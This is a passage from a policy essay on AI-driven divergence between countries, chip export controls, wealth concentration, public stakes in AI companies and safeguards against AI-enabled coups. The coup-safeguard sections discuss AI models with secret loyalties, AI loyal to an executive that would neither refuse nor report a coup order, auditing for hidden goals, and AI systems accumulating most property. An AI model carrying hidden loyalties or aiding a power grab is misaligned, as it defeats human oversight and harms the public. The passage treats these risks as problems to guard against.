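Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader was five times richer. The tougher of two policies, "full-stack denial", combines tight controls on advanced chips with limits on the leader's ability to build more hardware. Even a strong version prevented the 100-fold gap in only 12% of the runs with self-reinforcing progress. In runs without it, a medium version prevented the gap 67% of the time, though that figure comes from only about 80 runs. The other policy, keeping the leader's AI out of other countries' markets, did much less. Earlier action helped, and strong denial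 at an early stage prevented about a quarter of the 100-fold gaps in runs with self-reinforcing progress.

These results assume that the follower has something it can withhold from the leader. At present, the US and its allies control the most advanced parts of the chip supply chain. If the US is the leader and China the follower, the main resource to withhold is in the leader's hands, and the leader can widen the gap by restricting China's access to advanced chips.

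### Evidence from late 2026

AI companies have begun to measure how much AI speeds up their own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), success varied widely by type of task, and the agents failed at 75% of the tasks that involved writing inference code, the software that runs finished models.

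Doubling in seven months is fast, but a 46% success rate is compatible with a modest speed-up. If such tasks made up all of AI research and agents did 46% of them instantly, people would still have to do the other 54%, so research would go less than twice as fast. Sytsma's upper limit for λx assumes a fourfold speed-up. The bottlenecks that Jones described for the whole economy also apply inside a laboratory.

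Google DeepMind's measurements give less support to the idea of self-reinforcing progress. In its October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the company found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to the news site Decrypt's article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the company's internal index of AI capability kept rising at a steady rate.

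Yet *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement* (Faridi, 2026) reports that by late November Kavukcuoglu was describing recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, as a significant factor in the lab's latest advances and faster releases. Both statements can be true if AI now does much of the research work without having changed the overall pace. The measurement is better evidence than Kavukcuoglu's remark, though it is older. A faster pace would not by itself make λx positive, because no lab's lead grows if AI speeds up every lab's research equally.

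On diffusion, the US government has taken a step along the route Davidson considered most likely. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026). Chinese labs had been using Nvidia chips in overseas data centres without importing them. The Chinese lab Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources in the Business Times article *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026).

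If Moonshot is right, chip controls can make a follower's delay much longer. The rule also suggests that the US will give up some sales to stay ahead of China. But it restricts only computing power, and Chinese labs can still learn ideas from published research and products that anyone can buy.

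## 2025 and 2026: proposals to share the gains and divide control

Chip controls affect which country gets ahead, but not who in that country controls AI or receives the income from it. Some proposals aim to spread that income widely, while others aim to stop anyone from gaining unchecked power. A policy can achieve one aim without the other, since a ruler with a robot army could still pay everyone a generous income.

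### Why wealth could keep concentrating

Rich people tend to save more than poor people, but their saving has also helped workers. In the production equation with a = 0.3, doubling capital raises both output and wages by 23%. The return on each machine falls by 38%, because the number of machines doubles while the total income from them grows by only 23%.

The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025) that full automation would end this correction. Extra robots would not need extra workers, so the return on capital would stay high however much people accumulated. Wages might still be high in absolute terms, but nearly all income would go to the owners of capital. Those who saved more or earned better returns would keep getting richer relative to everyone else.

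Ownership is already very unequal. The richest 1% of American households own 54% of the publicly traded shares that households hold, and the poorest half own 1%. Poorer households have much of their wealth in ordinary houses, which would contribute little to an automated economy.

Differences in returns would then produce large differences in wealth. If two people each invest $1 million and reinvest all their returns, the one earning 10% a year has $117 million after 50 years and the one earning 5% has $11.5 million.

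Trammell and Patel expect richer people to get higher returns, partly because many fast-growing companies sell shares only to large investors. Private companies' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%, probably in part because more of a company's value now lies in technology it keeps secret. Large investors can pay experts to assess that technology, but small investors can't, so they offer less for the shares.

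A company can remove this barrier by selling shares to the public. AsianInvestor's *PIF concentrates US equities in SpaceX as AustralianSuper confronts AI shifts* (2026) reports that AustralianSuper, a large pension fund, faces such a sale by Anthropic. Ordinary savers could then own part of Anthropic through their pensions, but they would have missed its growth before the sale.

### A global tax on capital

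Trammell and Patel favour a worldwide tax on capital, with higher rates for larger fortunes. It would have to be worldwide because owners could otherwise invest elsewhere, and fast growth makes this easier. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries and, after one raises its tax, puts all new investment in the other. At a 5% return, the low-tax country has twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax country after about a decade. At a 100% return, this takes no more than a year.

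Other countries could try to punish a tax haven, but a haven that attracted enough robot factories might outgrow them all. Land and natural resources are easier to tax because owners cannot move them abroad. But natural resources account for only about 5% of world income, which limits how much a tax on them could raise.

Trammell and Patel accept that their tax would slow growth by discouraging saving. The economist Brian Albrecht objects in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) that it would also hurt workers. Suppose savers insist on earning 5% after tax. Without a tax, they would fund a machine that returns 8%. A 50% tax would leave them only 4%, so nobody would build the machine, and the workers who would have used it would earn less. Savers could not escape a worldwide tax by moving their money to another country, but they could still spend it rather than invest it. In the standard model,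 even giving workers all the revenue would not fully compensate them in the long run, because a smaller stock of capital reduces both wages and revenue.

Albrecht also doubts that labour's share of income would fall to zero. Unless machines are perfect substitutes for people, capital would have to grow faster than labour forever for that to happen, which requires a permanently high return. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year as better models appear, and savers want another 3% for waiting, new machines must always return more than 33% a year. Otherwise accumulation stops, perhaps with capital earning 70% or 80% of all income.

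The disagreement about the tax is partly about timing. Albrecht's objection is strongest while people still earn much of their income from work. Once wages are a tiny part of income, people lose little if the tax lowers them. A tax that started low and rose as wages' share of income fell might do less harm, though savers who expected the higher rates would invest less even before they took effect.

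In January 2026, Trammell and Patel added that a flat tax on consumption, with the revenue paid out equally to everyone, would spread income without discouraging saving. But a few people could still end up owning all the capital. Trammell and Patel prefer to tax capital itself because they also want to spread the power that comes with owning it.

The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, accepts that their conclusion follows from their assumptions but thinks the assumptions are absurd. The assumptions are that people will still own the capital, and that governments will still enforce property rights and collect taxes, after AI has surpassed people at everything. If AI systems could own property, they would be the best investors and would end up with nearly all of it. This objection suggests that staying in control is a harder problem than sharing wealth fairly, though it does not show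 that wealth would be shared fairly if people stayed in control.

Mowshowitz also argues that a very small tax could keep everyone rich. In an economy 100 times larger than today's, 1% of output would equal everything the world now produces. Extreme inequality would then be dangerous mainly because wealthy people could turn their money into political power.

A government could distribute the revenue as a universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. Nayebi (2025), in *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income*, derives a condition under which AI profits could fund one without new taxes or new jobs. Whether the payments lasted would depend on politics. Trammell and Anson Ho point out in *Controlling the capital after AGI* (2026) that rich countries already support many elderly and disabled people whose work has little market value. But governments in those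 countries still need the workers and voters these people live among.

### Public stakes in AI companies

In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues published an early proposal for sharing AI profits, the Windfall Clause. AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits, such as those above 1% of gross world product. That threshold is now more than $1 trillion a year, far more than any company has ever earned. The expected cost of the promise would be low, because most companies would never earn enough to owe anything.

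The leading proposals of 2026 would give the public shares in AI companies without waiting for such profits.

| Proposal | Who pays | Who receives | What triggers payment | How a company could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | AI companies that sign | People around the world | Profits above a set share of world output | Refuse to sign, or earn the profits through a company that has not signed |
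| Sanders's bill | Existing shareholders of large AI companies | Americans, through cash and public services | AI sales above $200 million a year | Move much of the business abroad, or limit dividends |
| OpenAI's plan | Companies that donate shares | American citizens | An agreement with the government | Refuse to join |

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) in June. It covers companies that sell AI models, AI computing equipment, data centres or advanced robots. Each would have to give a public fund half of the company by issuing new shares. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100 to the fund, halving its existing owners' stake.

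The fund could pay out 5% of its value each year. In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the senator's office estimates that this would initially provide more than $1,000 for every American. But the fund might struggle to raise the cash, because the bill bars payouts that would require it to sell its shares. Most of the money would have to come from dividends, which fast-growing companies often don't pay. With half the votes, the fund could block many decisions, but it would need other shareholders' support to force a company to pay a dividend.

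The bill includes several rules against avoiding the tax. Companies could not reduce what they owe by buying back shares. A company with other businesses, such as Google, would have to separate them from its AI business within 90 days. A company that moved its legal headquarters abroad while its managers stayed in the US would usually still count as American. But the bill makes an exception for companies with substantial operations in their new home country, so a company that really moved could still avoid the tax.

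Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, but President Trump could still veto the bill.

In April 2026, OpenAI published a paper proposing a Public Wealth Fund and described the paper's ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory" (*Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, 2026). The fund would buy long-term assets, including shares in AI companies and in businesses that use AI, and pay the returns directly to citizens. By July, OpenAI was discussing donating up to 5% of its shares to the government, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI proposes handing over up to 5% stake to US government*. OpenAI wanted its rivals to do the same, but Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI floats 5 percent government stake days after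 Washington delayed GPT-5.6* reported that Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated that they would.

Even if every company covered by Sanders's bill donated a 5% stake, the public would own a tenth as much as under the bill. A 5% annual payout would come to about $100 per person.

Companies may also have selfish reasons to offer shares. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and weak profits. *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (Axios, 2026) notes that a government with a stake in OpenAI would have a financial interest when deciding whether to limit the release of the company's models. A plan to share income could therefore weaken government oversight of an AI company.

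Both American plans would pay only Americans, even if the US outgrew the rest of the world. Poor countries might also find it harder to catch up, because they have grown quickly by giving underused workers better machines, and full automation would make those workers much less of an advantage.

### Safeguards against a coup

To stop a small group from seizing power, Forethought recommends safeguards against singular loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access. Different people could remove each of these three risks.

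Rules could require AI to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup. A company can put them in its model specification, the document that describes how its AI should behave, but its leaders can rewrite that document. Rules in a government contract are harder to change because both sides have to agree, although a government that disliked the terms could look for another supplier. If the rules were written into law, a legislature would have to act to repeal them.

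Somebody also has to interpret the rules. If AI followed the private intentions of the people who wrote them, those people would have hidden power. If it always obeyed a committee, the committee could stage a coup, and if it relied on its own judgement, plotters could look for loopholes. Forethought recommends testing AI on as many strange and controversial cases as possible, which would reduce the danger but could not cover every case.

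Auditors need access to a model's internal workings, training data and code to check it for secret loyalties. The leaders of the company that developed the model can withhold all of this unless a law or contract requires them to provide it. A simple ban on building secret loyalties would hinder honest research, because researchers train models with hidden goals to test whether auditors can detect them. Forethought suggests allowing such work but recording it and checking that it fits each researcher's job.

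Security measures inside the company have to bind executives as well as junior staff. Different teams could control different stages of development, and any use of a model without safeguards could require approval from several people. Developers could store a digital fingerprint of each finished model in several places, so that others could detect later tampering. A chief executive could order staff to abandon these measures, but human staff could refuse or report the order. AI systems loyal to the chief executive would do neither, so Forethought wants people to keep control of separate stages even after AI can do all the work.

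For the armed forces, Forethought recommends buying AI from several independent suppliers and preventing any one person from commanding enough machines to stage a coup. Large operations could require approval from several officers, and each machine could have an off switch that does not depend on its AI. The more speculative suggestions include banning autonomous weapons from firing at the country's own citizens. A head of state could undo many of these safeguards through military orders and purchasing decisions unless the legislature had made them law and the courts could enforce them.

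Forethought also advises governments against merging the leading AI companies into a single project unless necessary to reduce other risks. If a merger goes ahead, Forethought wants several companies to sell access to the project's AI, and wants legislators, courts and preferably allied countries to supervise the project. The president could weaken these arrangements by restricting access on security grounds, so the arrangements would need support from people the president could not dismiss.

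Forethought argues that even powerful people have reason to accept such limits now, because they do not know which of their rivals might otherwise get the chance to seize power. This argument should appeal to competing companies and political parties, but it is much less likely to persuade a leader who already expects to win.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Two companies have begun giving outsiders the kind of access that audits would need. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, had access similar to employees'. It compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

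OpenAI chose more organisations, announcing agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each works within an agreed scope and can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

Having four assessors makes it less likely that they will all miss the same problem, but an agreed scope could keep them away from where a plotter is working. Anthropic's arrangement offers closer access but relies heavily on one organisation. The companies' rights to redact or ask for delays could keep trade secrets and dangerous information private, but might also hide evidence when the public most urgently needs it. Unlike bank examiners, these evaluators have no legal power to enter, so a company planning a coup could try to end the arrangement or keep them away from its most important models.

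### Who should have dangerous capabilities?

Sharing AI with more people makes a coup harder, but also gives criminals, terrorists and foreign governments more opportunities to obtain it. Forethought therefore recommends sharing some capabilities more widely than others. AI that gives political and strategic advice should usually be public, so that no faction has much better advice than its opponents. AI that can find security flaws should first go to the people who protect important computer systems, and several parties should monitor how they use it.

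Military research is too dangerous to share widely, so Forethought wants several government bodies to supervise it. Employees and outside auditors should have access to AI that can do AI research, so they can detect secret loyalties.

If nobody were allowed to use a dangerous capability, a person who got around the restrictions would have exclusive access to it. Giving several trusted groups access protects against this, but it also creates more places from which somebody could steal the capability.

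### Income without control

If the citizens of a country that dominates the world economy owned a fifth of its capital, they would receive a fifth of the income from that capital, which could make them very rich. But if their shares carried no votes, they would have no say in what the companies do. Even if they had votes, an owner of the other four fifths could outvote them on every decision.

Trammell and Ho rank proposals by how much control they give citizens. A basic income gives them money but no control over companies beyond their votes in elections. With a public wealth fund, the government can also vote as a shareholder. Under "universal basic capital", citizens own shares directly and can cast any votes that come with them. The most extreme version gives each citizen a switch that can shut down some valuable equipment. People could then stop part of production, much as striking workers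 do today, but a faulty or hacked switch could also disable something essential.

Sanders's fund would give the public much more control than OpenAI's plan, but seven commissioners would exercise that control by casting half the votes in every large American AI company. The bill limits any party to four commissioners, requires them to publish their votes, and forbids them to coordinate competing companies. But the president would appoint them from lists written by the leaders of the Senate majority and the House. If one party controlled the presidency and both houses, it could choose a majority of friendly commissioners and gain influence over every leading AI company at once.
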